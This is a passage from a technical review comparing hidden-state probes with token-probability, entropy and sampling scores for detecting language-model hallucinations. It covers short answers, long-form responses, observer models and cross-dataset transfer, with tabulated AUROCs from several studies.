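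The extraction seems reliable. When the four models each extracted answers from 1,000 of their own TriviaQA responses, their success rates ranged from 95% to 99%.

Steps 2 and 3 have a weakness. On open questions, the text search handles most right answers and the second model handles most wrong ones. If the second model tended to cut answers off at a different place, a trained probe could learn that difference, while an untrained score could not exploit it in the same way. A deployed system also has no reference answer to search for. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) avoids both the reference answer and the second model by probing the last token of the first sentence, because models often state the answer early.

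Orgad and colleagues trained a probe at every layer and token position to see where it works best. AUROC was high immediately after the question, fell as the model wrote its response, and peaked at the exact answer tokens. It rose again towards the end of the response, but not as high. The last exact answer token gave better results than the first.

### A better token helps the output scores too

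An output score can also use the exact answer token. A minimum taken over a whole response may fall on "iconic" and thus measure doubt about an adjective. Taken over the answer alone, it measures doubt about "Hartford". Orgad and colleagues ran each output score both ways. Their main results, for the two instruct models, were these AUROCs:

| Detector | Mistral: TriviaQA | Mistral: Winobias | Mistral: Math | Llama: TriviaQA | Llama: Winobias | Llama: Math |
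|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean logit, whole response | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Mean logit, exact answer | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Minimum logit, whole response | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Minimum logit, exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| P(True), whole response | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| P(True), exact answer | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
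| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token of response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

On TriviaQA with Mistral, using the exact answer raises the probe's score from 0.71 to 0.85 and the minimum logit's from 0.63 to 0.75. The probe then leads the minimum logit over the whole response by 0.22, but its lead is only 0.10 when both detectors use the exact answer. More than half of the 0.22 lead therefore comes from using the exact answer, which doesn't require hidden states.

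With Llama, the probe's matched lead over the minimum logit is 0.04 on TriviaQA, 0.06 on Math and 0.32 on Winobias. The Math figure is uncertain because the test set has only about 650 problems, and the paper gives margins of ±0.027 for the probe and ±0.018 for the minimum logit.

Using the better token helps both kinds of detector by similar amounts on TriviaQA and Math. On Winobias, it improves the probe's performance by 0.10 for Mistral and 0.07 for Llama, while the minimum logit's performance falls by 0.06 in one model and stays the same in the other. Some later work adopts the matched comparison. For instance, *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) computes its logit and probability baselines over the exact answer tokens and places its probe on the last of them.

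### Leads across all ten datasets

The full results show how much the probe's lead depends on the dataset. The next table shows the AUROC of the probe at the last exact answer token minus that of the best output score Orgad and colleagues tried for that model and dataset. Picking the best score after seeing the results slightly favours the output scores, but they did not try token entropy or semantic entropy, so a stronger output score may be missing.

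| Dataset | Mistral base | Mistral instruct | Llama base | Llama instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| HotpotQA | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Movies | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| HotpotQA with passages | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Natural Questions with passages | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Math | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| IMDB | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
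| Winogrande | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| NLI | −0.09 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Winobias | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

The probe leads in 37 of the 40 cases. Its average lead is 0.05 on the three datasets that test recall of facts and 0.22 on Winogrande, NLI and Winobias. For the base models on TriviaQA, the minimum token probability over the exact answer, which needs no training, does as well as the probe (0.85 against 0.84 for Mistral, and 0.82 for both with Llama).

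The −0.09 result on NLI looks like an oddity. For the Mistral base model, the mean logit of the exact answer scores 0.93, while the mean probability of the same tokens scores 0.02, which is an almost perfect ranking in reverse. The minimum logit and minimum probability both score close to chance. Ordinary uncertainty about the answer is unlikely to produce this pattern, so some other property of the tokens, perhaps their number, probably separates right answers from wrong ones there.

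### Why a fixed choice differs from recall

When a model hasn't learned who wrote a novel, it often spreads probability across many plausible names and gives none of them much. Even a crude score based on token probabilities can therefore detect the missing knowledge. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) also found that output scores worked better on TriviaQA than on long text, although its probes still outperformed them.

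Each Winobias question contains both candidate answers. In "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", for example, "she" refers to the developer. A model that follows the stereotype picks the designer, and this mistake need not lower the probability it gives that word. Every output score that Orgad and colleagues tried on Winobias had an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.65 across the four models.

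A probe can also learn more from its labels when the model chooses from fixed options. A few thousand labeled trivia answers cannot teach a probe who wrote a novel that isn't among them, but 1,500 labeled Winobias answers may well teach it that the model tends to fail on sentences that go against a stereotype. On Winobias, a probe at the end of the question, before the model has picked a profession, reaches an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.82. It can only be detecting which sentences the model gets wrong, much as a probe can score well by detecting a difficult topic. At the exact answer, the AUROC rises to between 0.89 and 0.93, so the model's choice adds information.

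The smallest model in Villuri and colleagues' logic test answered yes to every question, so a probe that could tell valid conclusions from invalid ones could also detect the model's errors. Something similar may happen on NLI. If a model gives one of the three labels far more often than the others, a probe can detect many of its errors by learning the task itself.

The number of possible answers can't be the whole explanation, because IMDB has only two and the best output score still reaches 0.87 or 0.88 in all four models. Some reviews are mixed, and the models are presumably both less sure and more often wrong about those. Output scores seem to work better when the model is unsure about the answers it gets wrong, which is mostly true on IMDB and mostly untrue on Winobias.

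### Uncertain errors and confident errors

If so, the comparison between probes and uncertainty scores should also change with the type of error within one dataset. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. For example, when asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7b-instruct answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the correct answer, once. The researchers then trained a separate probe to recognize each pattern from the hidden states of a single response. The probes had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 for recognizing questions that produce more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model gives the same wrong answer at least half the time.

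That experiment had no output score to compare with. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, supplied one, in a paper mainly about using directions in the hidden states to change a model's behaviour. They gave 4,000 PopQA questions to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, and the prompt allowed the reply "I don't know". Each model gave one main answer, taking the most probable token at each step, and five sampled answers. The researchers sorted the questions as follows:

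| Class | Main answer | Sampled answers | Questions (Llama, Qwen, Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (C0) | Right | Any | 845, 472, 644 |
| Knowledge-available error (C1) | Wrong | At least one right | 71, 33, 35 |
| Uncertain error (C2) | Wrong | None right, and at most two repeat the main answer | 180, 123, 328 |
| Confident error (C3) | Wrong | None right, and at least four repeat the main answer | 259, 83, 576 |

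Errors that exactly three of the five samples repeat form a class between uncertain and confident (Cm). Abstentions form two more classes, one where at least one sample is right (AK) and one where none is (AU). The labels are rough because five samples can miss an answer the model can give. If each sample has a 5% chance of giving the right answer, all five miss it 77% of the time.

The probe uses the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Sadeghi and Becker trained it to predict whether any of the six answers would be right, and compared it with the entropy of the first answer token. Entropy was better at telling uncertain errors from confident ones, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.87, against 0.59 to 0.71 for the probe. The difference was statistically significant for Llama and Gemma. Combining the two did not significantly improve on entropy alone for any model. Qwen's 0.69 probably understates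 how well entropy works, since Qwen sometimes wrote out its reasoning before answering. The AUROC was 0.84 without the questions where the researchers had to measure entropy after that reasoning.

The researchers' class definitions favor entropy. An error counts as uncertain when the samples disagree, and samples tend to disagree when the model spreads its probability over several first tokens. The probe's training data, by contrast, had no labels for uncertain and confident errors. The result therefore shows only that a probe trained to predict whether the model can reach a right answer is a poor measure of how confident the model is in a wrong one. The hidden state may still contain that information.

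Entropy makes this distinction well but is not good at detecting confident errors. Sadeghi and Becker also tested a cut-off set so that about 10% of correct answers would exceed it. Entropy exceeded that cut-off on 78% of uncertain errors in Llama, 63% in Qwen and 88% in Gemma, but on only 22%, 24% and 41% of confident ones. At a similar cut-off, the probe also flagged uncertain errors more often than confident ones, by 21 to 32 percentage points. This agrees with Tan and colleagues' finding that probes do worse on errors the model repeats in every sample.

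The comparison changes when it includes abstentions. Sadeghi and Becker took all the questions where the main answer was not right, including abstentions, and tested how well each detector could pick out those where some sample was right. The probe led the entropy by 0.09 to 0.37, and for Llama and Gemma the entropy was close to chance or worse. A likely reason is that a model can give high probability to an "I don't know" reply, so the first token has low entropy even though the model has no answer to give.

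The probe learned mostly to predict when a model would decline to answer, because abstentions dominated its training data. The three models abstained on 57% to 78% of the questions, and abstentions made up 68% to 92% of the questions they did not answer correctly. This might make the probe's benefit look large, but anyone who reads a reply can see that the model declined, which is why Orgad and colleagues left refusals out. On wrong answers alone, Sadeghi and Becker found that the probe's lead was 0.13 for Llama and 0.17 for Gemma, with no advantage for Qwen. Its AUROCs were then only 0.61 to 0.64, and the class of knowledge-available errors was very small.

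### Probing before the first output token

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, reached a less favourable result for probes. They tested seven models on 500 TriviaQA questions. Six were base models of between 117 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and the seventh was an instruct model, Qwen2.5-7B. They compressed each hidden state to between 97 and 184 numbers and trained a logistic regression on four fifths of the questions at a time. Their probes covered the state just before the first output token (position 0) and the next four positions. The main output score, confidence, was the product of the token probabilities adjusted for length. They also name average token entropy as a baseline, but their table of results has AUROCs only for confidence:

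| Model | Share of answers right | Probe, best position | Confidence | Probe, position 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 | 0.619 |
| Pythia-160M | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 | 0.481 |
| Pythia-410M | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 | 0.631 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 | 0.663 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 | 0.658 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 | 0.603 |
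| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 | 0.630 |

Confidence does better than the probe in the five models with 410 million parameters or more, even though the probe's score is taken from its best position. The widest gap is 0.101, for Pythia-6.9B. The paper's abstract gives that gap as 0.157, but the table does not support that figure. The probe leads only in the two smallest models, by 0.032 and 0.008, and these leads mean little because the models gave only about 66 and 48 right answers.

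This result differs from that of Orgad and colleagues, whose probes matched or beat nearly every output score on TriviaQA, but the two studies had different setups. Roy and colleagues probed fixed positions instead of looking for the exact answer token, and they had about 400 training questions, compared with up to 10,000 in the earlier study. The results agree better when the probe positions are similar. At the end of the question, Orgad and colleagues' probes reached 0.74 for the Mistral base model and 0.73 for the Llama one, while the minimum token probability over the whole response reached 0.82 and 0.79. As expected, a probe that runs before the answer exists does worse on these base models than a score that uses the finished answer.

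Roy and colleagues argue that the probe is useful as an early warning, because confidence in an answer is undefined until the model has written some of it. A probe at position 0 could stop a risky medical answer before the user sees any of it, or trigger a document search first. In Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-7B, the probe did better at position 0 than four tokens later (p = 0.012 and 0.038), but neither difference is significant after a Holm-Bonferroni correction for testing seven models, which requires the smaller p-value to be below about 0.007. The warning is also weak. For the four models above a billion parameters, the AUROC at position 0 was between 0.60 and 0.66, so the probe ranked roughly a third or more of the pairs of a wrong and a right answer in the wrong order.

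The entropy of the first answer token can warn of an error before the model writes its answer, so the claim that output scores cannot give such a warning is also too broad. The model computes that token's probabilities from the final hidden state at position 0, which makes the entropy available at essentially the same moment as the probe's prediction, and it needs no labels. The claim does hold for perplexity, agreement between samples and any other score that needs a written answer.

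Sadeghi and Becker made nearly the same comparison, because their probe also runs before the model answers. Over all 4,000 questions, the probe was better than first-token entropy at predicting whether any of the six answers would be right, by 0.15 for Llama and 0.11 for Gemma. For Qwen, the two scored about the same (0.877 and 0.879). A probe can give a better early warning than entropy, although the many abstentions in that dataset probably explain part of its advantage.

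### Hidden states and labels together

None of these comparisons shows how much of a probe's advantage comes from the hidden states and how much from training on labeled answers. The amount of training data may also matter a good deal. Roy and colleagues' probes, trained on a few hundred labels, did worse than a score that required no training, though they also used different token positions from Orgad and colleagues' probes.

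*Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs* (2024) describes a design that can separate the contribution of hidden states from that of the labels. It trains a "white-box" detector on hidden states and a "grey-box" detector only on features based on token probabilities and entropy, so any difference between the two reflects what the hidden states add beyond those features.

Training a detector on labelled answers can make a large difference by itself. *Beyond Next Token Probabilities* (2025) follows Orgad and colleagues' set-up but trains its detector, LOS-Net, on the model's output distributions, without access to hidden states. LOS-Net outperformed the baselines in all six combinations of dataset and model. On IMDB, it beat the best baseline by about 0.32 for a Mistral model and 0.17 for a Llama model. Orgad and colleagues' probe beat the best whole-response score on IMDB by 0.35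 for Mistral-7b-instruct and 0.23 for Llama-3-8b-instruct, so a trained detector can achieve most of a lead that size on this dataset without hidden states.

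## Long responses and token-by-token detection

In tests on short answers, each response gets one label, right or wrong. A biography of several paragraphs may contain fifty names, dates and titles, and if the model made up eight of them, a single score for the whole text won't show which eight. Detectors for long text therefore score smaller pieces, such as claims, named entities or individual tokens. Training or testing a probe on these pieces requires a label for each one.

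### Doubt about wording

Token-level scores reflect uncertainty about wording as well as facts, and wording can vary far more in a long text than in a trivia answer. A long text can often continue with several different details, each phrased in several ways, so after "She moved to" the model may split its probability between "Paris" and "France" when both are true.

Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*, tested whether token probability and entropy can identify false claims in long answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 200 prompts from LongFact, a set of requests for factual information in 38 fields. The model then split its answers into short claims and checked them against Google Search results, which supported 2,394 claims and contradicted 223. The researchers scored the 223 contradicted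 claims and 223 of the supported ones using many versions of token probability and entropy. Some versions averaged over all tokens, some over only the least certain ones, and some over only the tokens that belong to entities. None reliably beat guessing, which Qin and colleagues attribute to the effect of wording on the scores.

Splitting the answer into claims may be part of the problem, because once the model rewrites a claim as a separate sentence, the tokens are no longer the ones it chose while answering. Token scores do better on the original text, at least in some cases.

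### The first token of an error

*First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) used RAGTruth, a collection of responses in which annotators marked every passage that the supplied documents do not support. Snel and Oh recomputed the token probabilities for responses from Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2, and compared tokens inside the marked passages with tokens outside them. For the first token of a marked passage, entropy and perplexity had AUROCs close to 0.8 in all four models. For later tokens, every score they tried had an AUROC only slightly above 0.5. The median passage was six to eight tokens long, so these scores missed most of the hallucinated text.

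The likely reason is that each token depends on the ones before it. A model that has not learned which journal published an article may spread its probability over many titles. Once it has written "Journal of the American", few continuations fit, so it assigns high probability to the rest of the invented reference.

The 0.8 figure probably overstates how well entropy would work as a detector, because many of the tokens outside the marked passages fall in the middle of a word or phrase, where entropy tends to be low whatever the text is about. A detector has to tell the start of a false name from the start of a true one, which Snel and Oh did not test separately. Results for the first token also varied widely between responses.

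Hidden states seem to show a milder version of the same pattern. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) trained classifiers on the activations of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, to mark each token as the start of a hallucinated passage, a continuation of one, or neither. A small neural network had an AUROC of 0.900 for starts and 0.716 for continuations. The two studies used different models and data, so they don't show how much better hidden states are on the later tokens.

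### Labelling every entity

In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues trained early probes to detect hallucinated passages in tasks where the model works from supplied material. The probes were reliable on data like their training data, but they generalized poorly between tasks and from errors planted by hand to errors that models made themselves.

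In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues moved to open questions with no supplied text and built a much larger and more varied training set in four steps.

1. They took the 2,280 LongFact prompts and added LongFact++, a set ten times as large. Most of the new prompts are questions on 1,000 narrow topics. The rest ask for biographies, for research overviews with references, and for the facts of landmark American court cases.
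2. The model under study wrote one response per prompt. An added instruction asked for as many names, dates and numbers as possible, which encourages invention.
3. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, picked out people, organizations, places, dates, quantities and citations. It labelled each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information", and the researchers counted the last two as hallucinated.
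4. They discarded any labelled entity that did not match the wording of the response, since the annotating model sometimes invented entities of its own.

To check the labels, the researchers had a person look up 50 entities, and that person agreed with the labels for 84% of them. They also planted 904 errors in 100 texts based on Wikipedia. The annotating model caught 729 of the errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities it had picked out from the unchanged parts. It hadn't picked out any of the 175 errors it missed.

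The AUROC mostly excludes missed errors of that sort, because it covers only labelled entities. False alarms are more of a concern, because an obscure but true detail can be labelled "Insufficient Information" and then counted as a hallucination. A probe trained and tested on such labels may partly learn to flag obscurity.

Entities are also an imperfect unit for marking errors, because many factual errors state a false relation between real people and institutions without getting any single name wrong. The annotating model sometimes marked a longer phrase in these cases, such as the claim that a senator's opposition had kept a treaty from being ratified. But half of the marked entities were no more than five tokens long.

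### Training on the most telling token

The simpler of the two detectors is a linear probe on every token's hidden state, about 95% of the way through the layers. The obvious training method would label each token of a false entity as an error. In "born in 2002", though, perhaps only the last digits are wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined a token loss with a span-maximum loss:

loss = (1 − ω) Σ wᵢ · L(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σ L(yₛ, max pᵢ over the tokens of s)

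The first sum runs over tokens i and the second over entities s. L is the usual loss for logistic regression, y is the label and p is the probe's output. The weight w is 10 for tokens inside entities and 1 elsewhere. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the loss shifts from using one label per token to using one label per entity.

Suppose the probe gives the three tokens of a false entity scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The average token loss is 1.34, because two of the scores are low. The span-maximum loss is only 0.11, because it uses only the highest score. If the entity were true, the same scores would give a span-maximum loss of 2.30, so the probe has to give every token of a true entity a low score to keep this loss small.

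In the tests, an entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. Perplexity and entropy follow the same rule, so they benefit when an entity's first token is uncertain. They also benefit because the entities are already marked. In live use the entities aren't marked, and entropy would rise on many harmless words that a trained probe has learned to score low.

### A LoRA probe changes the model

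The second detector adds LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which inserts small trainable matrices into the layers below the probe. Training adjusts these matrices along with the probe's weights, so the probe reads hidden states that differ from the original model's. The detector's success therefore shows that a modified copy of the model can learn to detect errors, but it does not show how much of the necessary information was already accessible in the original.

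The modification can also make the model's responses worse. With the default training setting, GPT-4.1 rated the adapted Llama 3.1 8B above the original in only 34% of comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 70.9% to 67.4%. Penalizing changes to the model's output probabilities largely solved this. With a moderate penalty, the adapted model won 53% of comparisons and scored 71.2% on MMLU, while its AUROC for detecting hallucinated entities on LongFact fell only from 0.894 to 0.890. The linear probe avoids the problem because it doesn't modify the model, but its AUROC is lower, at 0.854.

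### Results on long and short responses

Obeso and colleagues compared both probes with three output scores on four datasets. HealthBench contains medical questions that call for long answers, and MATH contains competition-style problems. The researchers used neither for training. These are the AUROCs for their two main models, both tuned to follow instructions:

| Dataset | Model | Perplexity | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
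|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.760 | 0.742 | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| LongFact | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.651 | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| HealthBench | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.645 | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.902 | 0.938 | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.812 | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
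| MATH | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.714 | 0.782 | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| MATH | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.780 | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

On long text, the linear probe outperforms the best output score by 0.09 to 0.23. The gaps are widest on HealthBench, where the output scores drop but the probe does as well as on LongFact, even though it was never trained on medical dialogues. Perplexity is well above chance on LongFact, but not in Qin and colleagues' test. This difference suggests that scoring entities in the original text recovers some of the signal lost when claims are rewritten.

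For the 8B model, the linear probe loses its lead on the other two datasets. Token entropy, which needs no training, scores higher on TriviaQA (0.938 to 0.918). Semantic entropy scores slightly higher on MATH (0.852 to 0.845), but a difference that small means little with only 500 problems. The LoRA probe does beat every output score there, but it requires changing the model.

The TriviaQA figures are high partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. They sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. This removes the borderline cases, so the figures aren't comparable with those from other TriviaQA tests. It also means that the question nearly determines the label, so a probe could score very well just by detecting questions beyond the model's knowledge.

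On TriviaQA, entropy is worse at detecting the 70B model's errors than the 8B model's, while the linear probe is better. This would fit Tan and colleagues' finding that errors repeated in every sample make up a larger share of a larger model's mistakes. But the models were tested on different sets of questions, which may explain some of the difference.

Perplexity and entropy are at a disadvantage on MATH. There are no entities, so an answer's score is the maximum over the entire solution, and uncertainty about the wording at a single point can determine that score. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it compares only the final answers from ten further solutions. The probe also uses the maximum over the solution, but it has learned to give low scores to ordinary words.

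### How much comes from the labels

All the output scores in the table are untrained, while the main probes learned from about 25,000 labelled responses. Obeso and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of the labels when they asked the models whether a sentence in their response contained a hallucination. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long text. Training the model on labelled sentences with LoRA adapters improved this only slightly, which suggests that labels alone do not produce the probes' results.

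Qin and colleagues got the opposite result from a similar comparison. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, again with LoRA, to answer "True" or "False" about separate claims. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on true claims and the accuracy on false ones:

| Detector | Labels for training | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model states a probability | No | 53.4% | 56.3% |
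| Agreement with 20 more responses | No | 69.1% | 71.9% |
| Model answers "True" or "False" | No | 69.9% | 72.3% |
| The same, after written reasoning | No | 74.9% | 74.8% |
| Probe | Yes | 74.4% | 77.0% |
| Model trained to answer "True" or "False" | Yes | 76.1% | 78.2% |

Here the trained verdict beats the probe on both datasets. One difference is that a separate claim can be judged on its own, whereas a sentence from the middle of a long response may depend on what came before. Qin and colleagues also restricted their probe to the last layer or an average over layers, which may have hurt its performance. The untrained prompt with written reasoning does about as well as the probe on LongFact, but generating that reasoning for every claim makes it far too slow to run while the model is still writing.

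When Qin and colleagues trained the probe on LongFact and tested it on biographies, its accuracy was 71.1%, slightly below the 72.3% from the plain "True" or "False" question. The results on HealthBench were steadier, possibly because Obeso and colleagues had many more training examples, from five models and a wide range of topics.

There is only weak evidence that nonlinear probes outperform linear ones. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) trained both kinds on Obeso and colleagues' annotations. The nonlinear probe had a higher AUROC on LongFact (0.953 vs. 0.902) but a lower one on HealthBench (0.955 vs. 0.965). Their perplexity baseline scored 0.46 on LongFact and 0.30 on TriviaQA, both below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Each probe's reported accuracy also matches its AUROC to four decimal places, which suggests a mistake in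 the table.

### Semantic entropy as a rival on long text

Semantic entropy was designed to compare several answers to one question, and Kossen and colleagues applied their semantic entropy probes only to answers up to a sentence long. A long response isn't divided into separate questions, so Obeso and colleagues cut the response off just before each entity, had the model write ten continuations of up to twice the entity's length, and scored the entity by their semantic entropy. GPT-4.1 judged which continuations had the same meaning.

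This method is weaker than the original, partly because the continuations may concern different facts. After "She was born in", one may give a year and another a town, and the method counts two true statements as disagreement. The text before the cut can also contain a made-up claim, and the ten continuations may agree only because they all build on it. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues' *Nature* paper instead turned each claim into questions and sampled new answers to them, which would have been a stronger baseline.

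Semantic entropy beats both token scores in both models on MATH, where it compares final answers. On LongFact and HealthBench, it never beats the better token score by more than 0.002, even though it uses ten extra samples per entity. The often-quoted comparison of 0.87 with 0.71 for the 70B model on LongFact is therefore weak evidence of what a good sampling method could achieve. The comparison does hold for single-pass scores, since token entropy also scores 0.71 there.

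Other sampling methods come closer to the probe. In Qin and colleagues' tests, measuring agreement with 20 further responses scored about five percentage points below it. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) compared probes with multi-sample methods on open models of up to 405 billion parameters. The probes performed about as well from a single response and used up to 100 times less computation. On long text, then, saving computation is a stronger reason to choose probes over sampling than accuracy is.

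### Recall and false alarms

A detector with an AUROC near 0.9 can still miss many hallucinations. Obeso and colleagues also measured recall, the share of hallucinated entities caught, with the cut-off set to falsely flag 10% of true entities. On LongFact, the LoRA probes caught 68% for the 8B model and 72% for the 70B model. The linear probes caught 59% and 65%, and the best output score caught 36% and 39%.

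If a response contains 50 entities and 10 are false, a detector with 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate flags seven false entities and four true ones, and misses three errors. If only two of the 50 are false, it flags one or two false entities and about five true ones. At the same cut-off, false alarms make up a larger share of the flags as a model's errors become rarer.

Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the 70B model whenever the probe's score for any token passed 0.5, and replacing the answer with a statement that the model didn't know. They tested this on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers. Accuracy on attempted questions rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share of questions attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from about 55% to 9%, and right answers from 21% to 10%. They consider losing more than half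 of the correct answers impractical for most uses.

### Training on one length and testing on another

Obeso and colleagues found that linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B transfer better from long responses to short answers than the reverse. This matters because short answers take far less work to label. Probes trained only on LongFact responses did almost as well on TriviaQA as probes trained on TriviaQA itself, with a loss of less than 0.05 in AUROC. Probes trained on short answers lost about 0.10 when tested on long responses, and more short examples did not close the gap.

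In the main results, the linear probe scored 0.854 on LongFact and perplexity scored 0.760. A loss of 0.10 from training only on trivia would therefore remove roughly all of the probe's lead.

The training examples may explain the asymmetry. On the trivia set, a probe may only need to recognize unfamiliar subjects. A biography mixes true and false details about the same person, so a probe has to tell them apart, and a probe that has learned to do this can still handle the easier trivia task.

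### Text that another model wrote

A probe can run on a different model from the one that wrote the text. This second model, the observer, takes the finished response as input and computes a hidden state for each token, which the probe then uses. Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe for each of five models on that model's own responses, then tested each probe on responses from the other four models. The AUROCs were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model figures. A probe for Mistral Small 24B also did about as well when trained on Llama 3.1 8B's labelled responses as when trained on Mistral's own.

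The observing model's hidden states depend only on the text and that model's own weights, so they contain nothing about the probabilities the writing model assigned or the alternatives it nearly chose, except what the text reveals. A probe that works on these states therefore cannot be detecting the writing model's uncertainty. Since it performs nearly as well as it does on its own model's text, most of the information these probes use must be available to another model reading the text.

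Several explanations are possible. The observer may know the relevant fact, or the text may have features that often accompany invented claims, such as very specific figures about an obscure person. The observer's own uncertainty could also contribute. Language models learn from much the same web text and probably lack many of the same facts, so a date that one model guessed may also be hard for another to predict. Scoring the same text with the observer's perplexity would help test this last explanation.

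Two further patterns suggest that what the observer model has learned matters. Probes on larger models did better regardless of which model wrote the text, although larger models also had more LoRA parameters to train. All the probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because that text contains true facts that a smaller observer has never learned. Tan and colleagues' finding that a second model's hidden states improved detection of self-consistent errors fits the same explanation.

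Gupta and Buscaldi tested whether a second model's hidden states can reveal hallucinations better than those of the model that generated the text. They measured how well classifiers found the first token of each hallucinated passage, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more informative than AUROC when the target is rare. On text from SmolLM2, the same type of classifier scored 0.471 with Gemma 2 2B's hidden states and 0.362 with SmolLM2's own. Because Gemma is the more capable model, they also tested the less capable SmolLM2 on text from Mistral 7B. The best classifier on SmolLM2's states scored 0.242 and the best one on Mistral's own states scored 0.221, compared with 0.005 for guessing.

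That second difference is too small to rely on. The test text had only 57 such first tokens, and the researchers trained each classifier with only one random seed. The observer's states gave better results only with classifiers that enforce a valid sequence of labels, while Mistral's own states did better with the two simpler classifiers. Still, the experiment makes it hard to argue that the model that wrote the text has a large advantage in detecting its own errors.

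A user of a text-only service could run its answers through an open model and probe that model, which requires one extra pass over the text. Probes on observer models have also worked on answers based on supplied documents. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 on RAGTruth responses from six models.

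## How well probes transfer to other datasets

Researchers usually test a probe on the same kind of question they trained it on. But chatbot users ask about subjects as varied as tax law, recipes and football, and nobody has thousands of labelled answers on every subject. A probe should still work on new subjects if it has learned something general about the model's errors, but its AUROC should fall towards 0.5 if it has only learned the patterns of its training set.

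Perplexity, token entropy and semantic entropy are not fitted to a dataset, so this test does not apply to them. Their AUROCs do vary between datasets, but not because of training data. P(True) is a borderline case when its prompt includes labelled examples, though Kossen and colleagues found that the source dataset of those examples usually made no difference.

In the side-by-side tests on short answers, the probe beat the best output score by an average of only 0.05 on the three recall datasets, so a transfer loss of 0.06 would make it worse than a score that needs no labels. On Winobias it led by about 0.3, so it could lose much more and still be worth using.

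A probe's AUROC can also fall because the new dataset is harder for every detector. To distinguish this from poor transfer, researchers need to compare the probe's AUROC on the new dataset with that of either an output score or a probe trained on that dataset.

### Transfer across ten datasets

Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of their ten datasets and tested them on the others. They present the results as two heatmaps, with one cell for each pair of training and test datasets. The first shows raw AUROCs, many of them above 0.5, which suggests the probes transfer to some extent.

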